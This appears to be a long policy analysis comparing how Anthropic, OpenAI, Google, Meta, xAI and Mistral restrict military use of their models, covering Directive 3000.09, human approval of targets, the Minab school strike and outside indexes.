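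More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on November 12 to oppose that plan. They asked Congress to require a warrant before agencies search Section 702 data for Americans' messages, and to close what they call the data broker loophole, which lets agencies buy data instead of getting a warrant for it. Only the second change would affect the Army's records from a million phones, because those records came from a seller, not a wiretap. The warrant requirement would protect only Americans.

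Congress is considering rules for military AI in the same defence bill. The Senate committee's draft, finished on June 10, mostly follows a proposal by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly each introduced bills on military AI, and the committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's. Congress could therefore renew Section 702 and regulate military AI in one law without deciding whether an agency may buy Americans' records and use a model to profile them.

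## What "human judgment" over the use of force rules out

The Senate's draft defence bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't describe what that judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google use versions of it. Almost everyone in this dispute can promise appropriate human judgment, but they disagree about whether a person has to approve each target and how much checking an approval has to involve.

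### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In the directive, the Department of Defense treats human judgment mainly as a matter of design, testing and training. Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt or has a waiver, three senior officials review it before formal development. They must verify, among other things, that:

- the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment in the way they plan to use the weapon
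- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input
- its way of choosing targets accounts for the risks to people and objects that are not targets
- there are plans to test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it
- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review

Before the weapon is fielded, officials check that tests have confirmed this, that operators are adequately trained, that the controls are easy to understand, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour. If later changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take the weapon beyond what they approved, it needs a new review. This could matter a great deal for a weapon built on a frontier model, because developers replace those models every few months. Officials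 would have to decide each time whether the new model was different enough to need another review.

None of this requires a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which describes the 2012 version, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version doesn't use it either. Yet a defence official cited the directive when assuring NOTUS that a person always takes part when the military uses autonomous systems. That may be what the military does, but the directive would allow it to do otherwise. Outsiders can't easily compare the military's practice with the directive, because the department has repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons go through the review, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)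 reported.

President Trump's deadline in NSPM-11 for updating the directive was September 3, 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by a machine's targeting recommendations (Gallego (2026)). The 2023 text barely covers such recommendations. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw that version, told NOTUS he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

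On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Officials want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Approving targets and setting conditions

A person can control a weapon by approving each target or by deciding in advance what the weapon may attack. The armed drone boat discussed earlier could sail under any of these orders:

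- **Confirm each ship.** The boat finds a vessel and waits for a sailor to approve the attack.
- **Attack that flotilla.** A sailor picks out a particular group of enemy vessels, and the boat decides which to hit first and when to fire.
- **Attack that class of ship.** An officer tells the boat to attack any patrol boat of a certain model inside a marked area until dawn.

Under the directive, the boat is semi-autonomous when it carries out either of the first two orders. A human's choice of a "specific target group" can count as selecting the target, and the glossary gives a particular flotilla as an example. The order to attack a class of ship makes the boat an autonomous weapon, because a type of target is not a specific group.

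OpenAI accepts advance decisions of this kind in its July principles. It writes that appropriate judgment does not require a human decision on "every discrete system action", but that people must make informed decisions about the conditions for using the system, including the type of target, the duration, the area and any other constraints. OpenAI is therefore willing in principle to count choosing a *type* of target as human judgment, though the Pentagon doesn't treat that choice as selecting the target.

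This arrangement isn't necessarily more dangerous. An officer who has spent two days establishing that no fishing boats enter the area at night may have exercised more judgment than a sailor who confirms ships every few seconds. But the officer's knowledge can go out of date, and if a storm diverts a ferry into the area at night, nobody looks at it before the boat fires. Having a sailor approve each ship protects the ferry only if the sailor has current information and enough time to use it.

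### How the companies' limits differ

OpenAI said in February that there would be no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". That exclusion would keep its models from running the boat under the order to attack a class of ship, however carefully the officer had set the conditions.

The contract clause that OpenAI published beneath it is much weaker. It bars the Pentagon from using the model to "independently direct" such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not clearly contain such a requirement. It requires designs that allow appropriate judgment, but an approved weapon may then select and engage targets with no further intervention. OpenAI could argue that requiring judgment amounts to requiring control. If the two differ, the clause would no longer stop the model from directing the boat once senior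 officials had approved it. The company's stronger protection in February was probably its cloud-only deployment, which keeps the model off the boat.

The July principles no longer use the word "direct". They bar systems that find, choose and attack targets by themselves, unless there are "appropriate levels of human authorization" and people have set the system's operating limits. Other targeting work can be approved, but systems that automate substantial parts of it, or perform critical steps close to a decision to use force, need "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI says a review should consider the system's role in targeting, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it.

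OpenAI also says it will ask whether a system allows real human judgment "during the act of decision-making". That is hard to reconcile with letting people decide in advance. When the boat attacks a ship that nobody has looked at, the last human decision may have been made eight hours earlier. OpenAI could reply that giving the order was the act of decision-making, but then the test adds little protection against what happens after the boat leaves port.

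Anthropic's named exclusion covers weapons that remove people "entirely" from selecting and engaging targets. It would rule out the order to attack a class of ship and permit the order that requires confirming each one. The flotilla order is harder to place, because a person selects the group and the boat does the rest. Shoker thinks Amodei's openness to more reliable autonomous weapons would be less restrictive than current US policy. That is a fair worry about the future, but Anthropic currently refuses a category of weapon that the directive would allow after review.

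### A thousand targets in five and a half hours

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 proposed targets for a headquarters, and one officer spends 20 seconds approving each. A person would have approved every strike, and the work would take just over five and a half hours without a break.

| Text | Does it forbid this? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably not | An officer selects each target, and the ranking software may not count as a weapon system |
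| OpenAI's February exclusion | Probably not | The model isn't directing an autonomous weapon |
| OpenAI's February contract clause | Probably not | A human gives the approval |
| OpenAI's July principles | Perhaps | Judgment must be "meaningful in practice" |
| Anthropic's named exclusion | No | A human takes part in every decision |
| Anthropic's public usage policy, November 2026 | Yes, unless a government exception applies | It bans targeting software |
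| Google's reported terms | Probably not | "Appropriate" oversight is undefined, and "should not" may create no duty |

Of the companies' texts, only Anthropic's usage policy clearly forbids the arrangement, and Anthropic was ready to relax it on this point for the Pentagon. Critics of the arrangement can find the most support in OpenAI's July principles, where the company warns that reviewers may "lack the bandwidth" to assess a system's output. An officer with 20 seconds per target seems a plain example. However, OpenAI promises only to consider such risks and to help its customers design better tools, and it sets no minimum time for a review.

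The law of armed conflict may be stricter than most of these texts. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, that an army can't choose a method that leaves too little time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. If that is right, approving targets this quickly could be unlawful when nothing forced the officer to hurry, and even a contract for "any lawful use" would not permit it. But the military's own lawyers would normally make that judgment first, and they might accept 20 seconds for a target that other staff had already checked.

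#### Why a quick approval may add little

People tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. Human Rights Watch adds that officers may trust statistical inferences more than they should, and that the screen may not show that the underlying data are incomplete or contaminated. An officer in this position is applying the law to information about the battlefield that she cannot check.

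A low error rate makes the problem worse. If 20 of the 1,000 entries are mistakes, the officer sees 49 sound targets for every bad one, and after the first hundred or so she has good reason to expect the next to be sound. She could approve everything and be right 98 percent of the time. To find the mistakes, she needs information from outside the list, such as a recent photograph or a second database.

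If such a check took ten minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, or one long shift for 20 officers. An army could manage that, but it would lose part of the saving in staff and time that makes the software attractive. It is also unclear whether ten minutes would be enough. Shoker notes that militaries are still developing ways to test whether people working with AI rely on it too much.

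A broader definition of a weapon could help. In a CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat the whole AI-enabled "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The headquarters' software that produced the list would still not be autonomous, because the officer approves each target, but the directive's rules on realistic testing, understandable controls and operator training would then apply to it.

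### The drone swarm trial

In the Pentagon's drone-swarm trial, OpenAI's open-weight models turned spoken commands into digital ones. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, ran the trial with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. OpenAI gave its assurance about the usage policy on February 12, 2026, and announced sixteen days later that nobody could use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The trial had already raised the question of what "direct" means.

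Suppose a commander tells a drone swarm to search a channel and attack any patrol boats north of the bridge. The model converts the order into coordinates, a type of target and an instruction to attack. Whether the model has directed a weapon depends on whether "directing" means choosing the targets, which the commander did, or giving the weapon the instructions it acts on, which the model did. Under either definition, the drones could attack the wrong boats if the model wrote "south" instead of "north".

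Shoker objects to judging the model apart from the system around it, because people and machines in such a system share authority. She calls the trigger the "least AIish component" of an AI weapon. OpenAI's July principles partly address this objection by requiring reviewers to consider a system's role in targeting and its proximity to force. Reviewers could still approve the swarm, because a spoken order that set the type of target, the area and the time limit would cover most of what OpenAI asks humans to decide.

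The directive may not have applied to the trial. In 2023, Breaking Defense reported Horowitz as saying that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes early prototypes and field experiments. An experimental swarm could therefore fly before any of the senior reviews, which makes the developer's own policy more important at that stage.

The trial is good evidence that OpenAI's wording was unclear, but weaker evidence that anyone broke a rule. Under most of the texts, whether a rule was broken depends on whether the drones selected their own targets, which Shoker's account does not establish.

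### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in the city of Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reports at least 175 dead, most of them children, while The Decoder cites an estimate of 120 children killed.

Accounts of Claude's role also conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Claude with Maven to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. But Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* quotes a source close to Anthropic as saying that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up lists of targets. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a model can rank or describe targets that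 someone else has listed. None of them shows that Claude proposed the school as a target.

Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports a preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command created the coordinates for the Iran school strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The military was also examining whether AI models had contributed, but officials told the Times that the mistake was ultimately "human error", and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Satellite images showed that the school had new walls and its own entrance, but reviewers who didn't compare them with older images had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

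The Los Angeles Times, as cited by The Decoder, later reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site years before the strike. Investigators found that the military had missed the analyst's note and that its systems did not exchange information.

#### An investigation without a public report

The Pentagon does not appear to have formally released its findings on the Iran school strike by early December 2026, though lawmakers quoted by Egypt Independent said investigators had reportedly submitted them in April. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike. Later that month, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran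 school strike*). The Senate Armed Services Committee had also voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released them, according to Amnesty International.

In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) reported that officials knew within hours that the US military was responsible. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so it has an interest in the story, but its account of preventable failures fits what the American newspapers had found. These reports don't establish whether investigators cleared Claude or only found a more immediate cause.

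#### What the final human decision could catch

Amnesty International reports that Amodei denied any breach of Anthropic's red lines, saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". He is right by Anthropic's definition, because the weapon was not fully autonomous and the exclusion covers no other aspect of targeting.

The approval still did not protect the children. An officer who sees the same outdated record as everyone before her can't correct it by approving the strike. Minab is poor evidence that AI chooses bad targets, because an older process run entirely by people could have failed in the same way. It is much better evidence that a final human decision is a weak safeguard against bad data, and Anthropic's named exclusion requires little more than that decision.

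A missed warning is also relevant to whether the strike was lawful. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If so, the attack broke the law of armed conflict whatever software the officers used, and a contract limited to lawful uses did not prevent it.

### Calls to stop supplying AI for targeting

Rights groups draw a stronger conclusion from the war in Iran. In the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, published by Amnesty International on June 16, 2026, a coalition of organisations and individuals say they want companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the kill chain. They argue that when machines generate targets quickly enough, human review risks becoming a "rubber stamp". They reject both a "human in the loop" and guardrails built into models as solutions at present,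 so their objection applies to OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's exclusion.

Their demands are less uniform than the opening call. They ask companies to refuse contracts with forces that commit possible violations of international law. They ask states to halt AI use in targeting altogether, and to stop selling even non-lethal decision-support systems to militaries until real accountability and human control are possible. Read strictly, the last demand could cover a language model that helps a headquarters plan fuel deliveries.

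Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and describes conditions under which governments could lift it. Two of these are that operators can understand and trace what a system does, and that the speed and scale of attacks stay within what users can mentally handle. The second is more useful than "appropriate human judgment" because researchers could test it by planting known errors in a list of targets and measuring how many of the errors officers catch at different speeds.

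The reply is that AI can make force more precise. OpenAI writes in its principles that AI may help people reduce error and notice relevant patterns sooner. The Minab strike gives this argument some support, because a model that compared old satellite images with new ones, or found the analyst's note, might have prevented it. If developers stopped supplying models to armies, the officers who need such tools would not have them, and armies would go on choosing targets from records that people had failed to update.

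Greater precision per strike doesn't guarantee less harm overall. Suppose an army that attacks 300 targets makes a serious mistake in 2 percent of cases, or six times. Software halves the error rate but lets the army attack 1,000 targets in the same period, so it now makes ten serious mistakes. The extra strikes might shorten the war and save lives later, but the army would need more than a lower error rate to show that.

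The joint statement's signatories think the evidence from Iran and Gaza already shows that AI makes war more destructive, but the evidence from Iran is too weak to show this. The United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, and officials credit AI for much of the campaign's speed. However, nobody outside the military can compare the campaign's error rate with that of a slower one.

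The precision argument is strongest for a model that only removes targets, for instance by flagging any entry on a target list that might be a school. A false alarm delays a strike, and a missed school leaves the officers no worse off than before, provided they don't treat the absence of a warning as proof that a site is safe. But a model that proposes targets can add a school that no analyst would have listed. Anthropic's ban on targeting software and Google's reported clause don't distinguish between removing and proposing targets. OpenAI's reviewers could, since they are supposed to consider a system's role in the targeting process.

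## Firm rules or graded scrutiny: how the positions compare

OpenAI judges targeting work case by case, so its reviewers can treat a model that removes doubtful targets differently from one that proposes new ones. A flat ban on targeting software treats both the same. But anyone can tell what a flat ban forbids by reading it, while only OpenAI knows how its reviewers would decide. Each company sets out its balance between flexibility and predictability in its own format and terms, so comparing the policies requires a common set of questions.

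### Eight questions for six companies

The table covers what each company had published about armed forces and intelligence agencies by early December 2026. A "no" means only that the company hadn't published it by then.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there one public document on military use? | No | Yes, since July 2026 | No | No | No | No |
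| Are uses excluded by name for governments? | Yes, two | Yes | Only in a press statement | Not for approved governments | Only weapons of mass destruction, for all users | Not on customers' own servers |
| Are the main terms defined? | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Do the public rules cover government customers? | Yes, until a contract changes them | Yes | In general terms | Only those Meta hasn't exempted | Unclear | Only on Mistral's platform |
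| Are exceptions disclosed? | Their existence, but few terms | Their existence, and parts of one contract | No | Yes, by country | No | No |
| Is the decision-maker named? | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Are changes announced? | Yes, for the usage policy | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Is compliance by governments reported publicly? | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the table because their terms for classified work aren't public. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba would get a "no" in nearly every row.

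OpenAI is the only developer with a document written specifically about military and national-security use. It had none when it signed its Pentagon contract, and The Intercept (2026) described its executives and researchers explaining the terms through "a string of posts to X". The July principles filled much of that gap, but the contract still matters because its exclusion on directing autonomous weapons is stricter than the one in the principles.

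Anthropic's two exclusions come from Amodei's statements, and the usage policy doesn't contain them. However, the Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic updated its exceptions page on March 16, 2026, and it reads the new version as formalising both limits. If that reading is right, the limits now appear in a standing document as well as in statements Anthropic made during a dispute.

Both companies get "partly" for definitions. Amodei defined a fully autonomous weapon but not "mass" surveillance. OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance in some detail, but it lists practices without saying how many people must be affected. One of these practices is fabricating evidence, so under a literal reading, an officer who used a model to frame a single suspect would be conducting mass surveillance. OpenAI surely wants to forbid that too, but a definition of mass surveillance is an odd place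 to do so.

Google's AI principles apply to all its work, so they cover its work for the Pentagon in a general way. Its more specific terms may not apply under a government contract. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which Amnesty International also published, calls for an end to supplying AI for targeting. It cites reports that Google and Amazon suspended their terms of service in contracts with the Israeli government. If those reports are right, the two companies' standard terms don't reliably show what that customer may do.

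Meta permits a lot, but it also discloses its exceptions best. It named the countries whose armed forces may use Llama, so anyone can check whether the German army is allowed to, which isn't possible for Claude. Meta says much less about what those armed forces may do with the model, beyond requiring them to use it ethically, responsibly and in line with international law.

Anthropic announces policy changes more openly than OpenAI or Google. It published its latest usage policy on October 8, five weeks before it took effect, and the page links to the previous version. OpenAI's changelog and Google's 2025 announcement left out the bans the companies were dropping.

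The last row leaves out the misuse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, because those concern users who broke the ordinary rules. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote about state media outlets and government propaganda offices that had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. It has also found several attempts to develop software for guiding or controlling weapons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge. Neither company is known to publish anything similar about the agencies it has approved. In October OpenAI told California's governor that it supported mandatory annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast, but nothing suggests that the audits would cover its military contracts.

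### Texts that mix rules and review

OpenAI's principles include both firm rules and graded scrutiny in a single list. Some rules leave almost nothing to judge, such as the ban on automated determinations that a person meets the legal standard for arrest. If a police force built such a system with ChatGPT, a journalist who found out could quote the rule, and OpenAI would have little room to argue. Targeting is "not categorically disallowed" and gets "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI gives its reviewers three things to consider but names no finding that would require them to refuse.

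Even OpenAI's firm exclusions are provisional, because the company says it bases them partly on its "current understanding of the technology's capabilities, risks, and safeguards". That makes sense for autonomous weapons, where the main worry may be that the model makes mistakes, but less sense for domestic surveillance, because better technology would not make persecution more acceptable. OpenAI probably meant the phrase as a general caution, but it would let the company drop any exclusion on the list without contradicting itself.

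Anthropic combines firm rules and graded scrutiny differently. Its usage policy contains prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for certain products such as chatbots and agents. The prohibitions are firm for ordinary customers, but Anthropic may adjust them for a government if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate. Military customers are therefore subject to that review and to two exclusions.

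The November policy requires a qualified operator to watch any autonomous hardware connected to Claude that could hurt someone, and to stop it if necessary, IT之家 reports. A safety inspector could easily check whether this is being done. No company has published an equally concrete requirement for the person who supervises a government's weapon.

A fully clear principle would also commit the company to a consequence for violations, and none of the six does this for governments. Anthropic "may" warn, limit, suspend or terminate a user it suspects of a violation. OpenAI "may" narrow, suspend or end a partnership, and its Pentagon contract gives it the right to terminate but doesn't require it to. A decent reason for this caution is that a supplier that had promised to cut off any army that broke a rule might have to do so in the middle of an operation, with soldiers depending on the software.

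Cutting off access may also be slow. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), an academic paper that discusses the Anthropic dispute, Claude kept processing targets after President Trump's ban because the military had built it too deeply into classified systems to remove. A company could still commit to a milder consequence, such as refusing to supply the next model or notifying a legislative committee.

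### The case for firm rules

People can hold a company to a specific limit it has stated. In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing OpenAI to accept "all lawful purposes", Altman wrote in a memo that AI "should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons". He called these limits, together with human involvement in high-stakes automated decisions, "our main red lines", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). In the July principles, OpenAI accepts a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself, provided there are "appropriate levels of human authorization" and limits that people have set. The later limit is looser, which nobody could show if Altman had written only that OpenAI took autonomous weapons seriously.

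Firm published rules also let outsiders see whether a developer keeps its commitments when a customer objects. During the negotiations, Just Security, a law and policy journal, published an article on whether AI companies' safety commitments were real or would be dropped for a sufficiently powerful customer. Anthropic publicly kept its two exclusions and lost the contract. Axios reported that xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses. Because xAI had published no limits for military customers, outsiders can't tell whether it gave anything up.

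A company also writes a rule before it knows who will ask for an exception. A reviewer, by contrast, considers a request from a particular customer, perhaps one with a $200 million contract, and works for the company that would be paid. Even an honest reviewer may find it easier to think of reasons to approve than to refuse. With a written rule, an employee who wants to refuse can point to the text instead of having to make the whole case again.

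Even a firm rule can be reversed. One of the firmest in this history was a condition of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind. According to the Future of Life Institute, it kept DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work. Twelve years later, Google agreed to supply Gemini, which DeepMind builds, for classified military use. The condition didn't prevent that agreement, but it makes the size of the reversal hard to dispute.

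### The case for reviewing each use

Firm rules can forbid harmless uses, a problem that review can help with. Anthropic bars users from putting weapons on unmanned vehicles. Read literally, the rule might cover a bomb-disposal robot, since many of these carry a device that fires a jet of water or a slug into a suspect package. Anthropic presumably doesn't want to stop bomb disposal. A reviewer could approve the robot in minutes, but under a strict rule somebody would have to rewrite the policy or pretend that the device isn't a weapon.

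Firm rules can also fail in the opposite way, by allowing harmful uses they don't name, and this is more serious. Suppose an army asks a model to write to the mothers of enemy conscripts, using their sons' names and photographs, to break the families' morale. This may well be lawful, and neither of Anthropic's named exclusions covers it, because it involves no autonomous weapon or domestic surveillance. A company that promised only to enforce its list would have no stated reason to refuse. A reviewer applying OpenAI's first principle, that government uses of AI should benefit people, would at least have some basis for objecting.

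Supporters of rules can answer that a company can update its list. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, partly in response to new kinds of misuse. In October it gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns into one section; they had been spread across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Annual revision helps a list cover new cases, but it doesn't help with an unforeseen request that arrives between revisions, and model capabilities now change a good deal within a year.

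Firm rules and graded scrutiny seem to suit different uses. A rule works well where a company can recognise the use in advance and would refuse it in any circumstances, such as a system that decides by itself whom to detain. Most headquarters work doesn't meet those conditions, because the same summary of intercepted messages might support an evacuation or an air strike. The main weakness of graded scrutiny is that the public learns nothing from it. If companies published even rough accounts of what they approved and refused, people could work out the rules the reviewers were following. OpenAI's internal "case law" would let only its employees do this.

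### Shoker's charge of "optionality"

Shoker suspects a less respectable reason for vague terms. In February 2026 she wrote that frontier AI companies had no coherent policies on military use, and that their vague and changing texts let leaders preserve "optionality". An executive who has made no definite commitment can accept one contract and later refuse a similar one without breaking a promise. Shoker drew only on public reporting, but her colleagues at OpenAI had often asked her for feedback on military usage policies, and she had watched the company revise them several times.

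She also thinks the companies should be more candid with their own employees. She gives the example of a Slack message from Altman to staff, which she says left "ample room for guesswork".

Shoker predicted that the policies would probably change again, and over the next ten months they did. OpenAI amended its contract, published its principles and revised its usage policies. Anthropic changed its exceptions page and its usage policy, and Meta released a model with no military ban. These changes support her description of the texts as volatile, but they are weaker evidence about motives, because some of them made the companies' positions clearer. For instance, OpenAI's March wording on purchased data ruled out an option that the February wording had left open.

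Companies' use of their freedom has also been mixed. As Shoker pointed out, OpenAI's assurance about the drone-swarm trial was consistent with either answer. Google withdrew from the same Pentagon challenge after an ethics review, a year after dropping its ban on weapons, so loose terms evidently allow a company to refuse work as well as accept it.

The best reply to Shoker is that a company using a vague term such as "appropriate human judgment" is being honest that the answer isn't known yet. Shoker herself concedes that nobody agrees on what adequate human supervision of a weapon means in practice. If a company announced that the term meant two minutes per target, it would be inventing a standard without evidence, and commanders might then treat two minutes as sufficient even for targets that needed an hour.

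That is a good defence of how the companies draft their policies, but it doesn't excuse their silence once reviewers have decided a case. OpenAI must by now know whether it thinks the swarm trial complied with its usage policy, yet it doesn't appear to have told the public. Secrecy could justify withholding operational details, but the trial was already in the news, and a yes or no would have revealed very little. Shoker's explanation accounts for this silence better than uncertainty does.

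A reader who works on responsible AI in financial services commented under her post that phrases like "all lawful purposes" wouldn't "survive five minutes" with a financial regulator. The comparison is useful partly because the two cases differ. A bank writes for a regulator that can demand a clearer answer and punish a false one, whereas in a Pentagon contract the government is the customer, and in 2026 it was demanding the loose phrase.

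Clearer drafting would not fully satisfy Shoker. She signed the joint statement on AI in warfare, as did seven people who listed OpenAI as their affiliation. The signatories would object even to a clear company rule if it allowed targeting whenever an officer approved each strike.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most prominent outside comparison of these companies. The Summer 2026 edition added "Military Use of AI" as one of its 37 indicators. The institute gave seven reviewers evidence on nine companies, collected up to June 3, 2026. For the military indicator, the evidence was a summary of each company's main deals and latest public stance.

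These summaries are a useful record of who has worked with whom. They include OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defending against drones, announced in December 2024, and Mistral's 2025 partnership with Helsing, whose strike drones Ukraine has used, to develop models that help military platforms interpret their surroundings.

But the institute published no grade for military use. The indicator is one of nine in a domain called Current Harms, and reviewers gave each company a single grade for the whole domain, with no fixed weights for the indicators. If a reviewer had weighted all nine equally, moving a company from an F to an A on military use would have raised its domain score by about 0.44 points, a little more than the step from C to C+, and its overall score, which averages six domains, by about 0.07.

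The actual influence was probably smaller for most companies, because the institute reports that reviewers weighed military use explicitly only for Anthropic. Their published remarks are mostly about other things:

| Company | Current Harms grade | What reviewers' published remarks concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B- | Good benchmark results and firm red lines, but "questionable military engagements" |
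| OpenAI | C | Good benchmark results, and alleged links to self-harm and wrongful death |
| Google DeepMind | C | Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm connected with Character.AI |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | Better benchmark results than expected, and an incident with an AI agent |
| Z.ai | C- | Little specific to the company |
| Meta | D- | Children's safety and sexual-companion chatbots |
| DeepSeek | D- | Poor benchmark results |
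| xAI | F | Sexual images made with Grok, including images of minors |
| Mistral | F | Poor benchmark results |

The grades therefore can't show which company has the clearest or strictest military policy. Z.ai and Alibaba both score above Meta, though neither has published anything like Meta's list of approved governments. DeepSeek has the same grade as Meta but has published no position. The reviewers' remarks in this domain suggest that Mistral received an F because of its models' benchmark scores, rather than Mensch's view that deployment isn't his business.

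The grading scale doesn't measure clarity either. An A means no meaningful safety failures and negligible potential for harm, and an F means widespread failures with minimal or ineffective safeguards. A company could have a clear policy of selling to any military and get no credit for the clarity. The institute also defines the domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes", so an indicator that is partly about policy and transparency doesn't fit well there.

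The index treats Anthropic a little perversely. Anthropic is the only company whose military-use safeguards are singled out for strengthening in the main recommendations, even though xAI and Mistral have published fewer limits. Reviewers had more to judge in Anthropic's case because of its reported link to the Minab school strike and its very public fight with the Pentagon. Other companies may avoid similar criticism just because they disclose less about their military work.

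The institute's summary of results at one point describes xAI as committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints". Its evidence sheet attributes those words to Hegseth, who used them in January when he announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's network. The phrase may describe xAI's attitude well enough, but it came from xAI's customer, the Pentagon.

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it warns that some of the military entries rest on contested reporting. It also isn't neutral on this subject, having organised the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The index's evidence predates OpenAI's principles, Anthropic's November usage policy and Meta's Muse Glimmer. The institute describes the index as twice-yearly but doesn't appear to have published a newer edition by early December.

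### Letters, contract lists and academic work

Amnesty International wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI on May 5, 2026, asking about the human rights risks of military use. OpenAI answered on May 12. Anthropic had not answered by the time Amnesty published OpenAI's reply, according to *Global*, the Amnesty page that introduces it.

In its letter, OpenAI restates the three exclusions in its Pentagon contract and argues that the use of AI in conflict is "increasingly unavoidable", so the relevant question is how to reduce the harm. The letter names no decision-maker, discloses no exceptions and reports nothing about compliance so far. OpenAI also writes that it "will incorporate" technical guardrails, though it had signed the contract more than ten weeks earlier and defended it largely on the strength of its safeguards. The classified system may not have been running yet, but the letter doesn't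 make that clear.

OpenAI still deserves some credit for answering Amnesty. Anthropic did not reply. It was suing the government over the same subject, and its lawyers may have wanted to limit correspondence, though the company had made several public statements. One unanswered letter is weak evidence about Anthropic's policy, but it left Amnesty without an explanation of the exceptions, the part of the company's position that outsiders most need explained.

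Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, produced with the peace organisation PAX, focuses on military contracts. It profiles 17 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and the five largest arms producers. The list includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI), but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Mistral. The two organisations deliberately chose the biggest companies and don't present the survey as exhaustive.

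A key finding of the survey is that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". Google's removal of its 2018 list fits that description well, but the claim would be too sweeping for AI developers generally, since Anthropic gave up a contract to keep two of its limits. Including Palantir and Anduril makes the survey more useful, because contractors like these build the products that soldiers use. A commenter on Shoker's post who had defence contracting experience similarly argued that contractors create the most prominent risks and that experts rarely discuss them. Even if a developer's rule is clear, soldiers may not know which limits apply when the contractor works under unpublished terms.

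No index or academic study appears to have compared the companies' military terms question by question, though academic and policy researchers have studied related subjects. MacKenzie describes an online tool from the advocacy group ARI that compares 45 countries' military AI policies on procurement, ethics and safety, with quarterly updates planned. The tool can help explain what "lawful" means in a given country, but not what a supplier has agreed to. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the Future of Life Institute lists among related efforts, measures how open developers are about their models in general.

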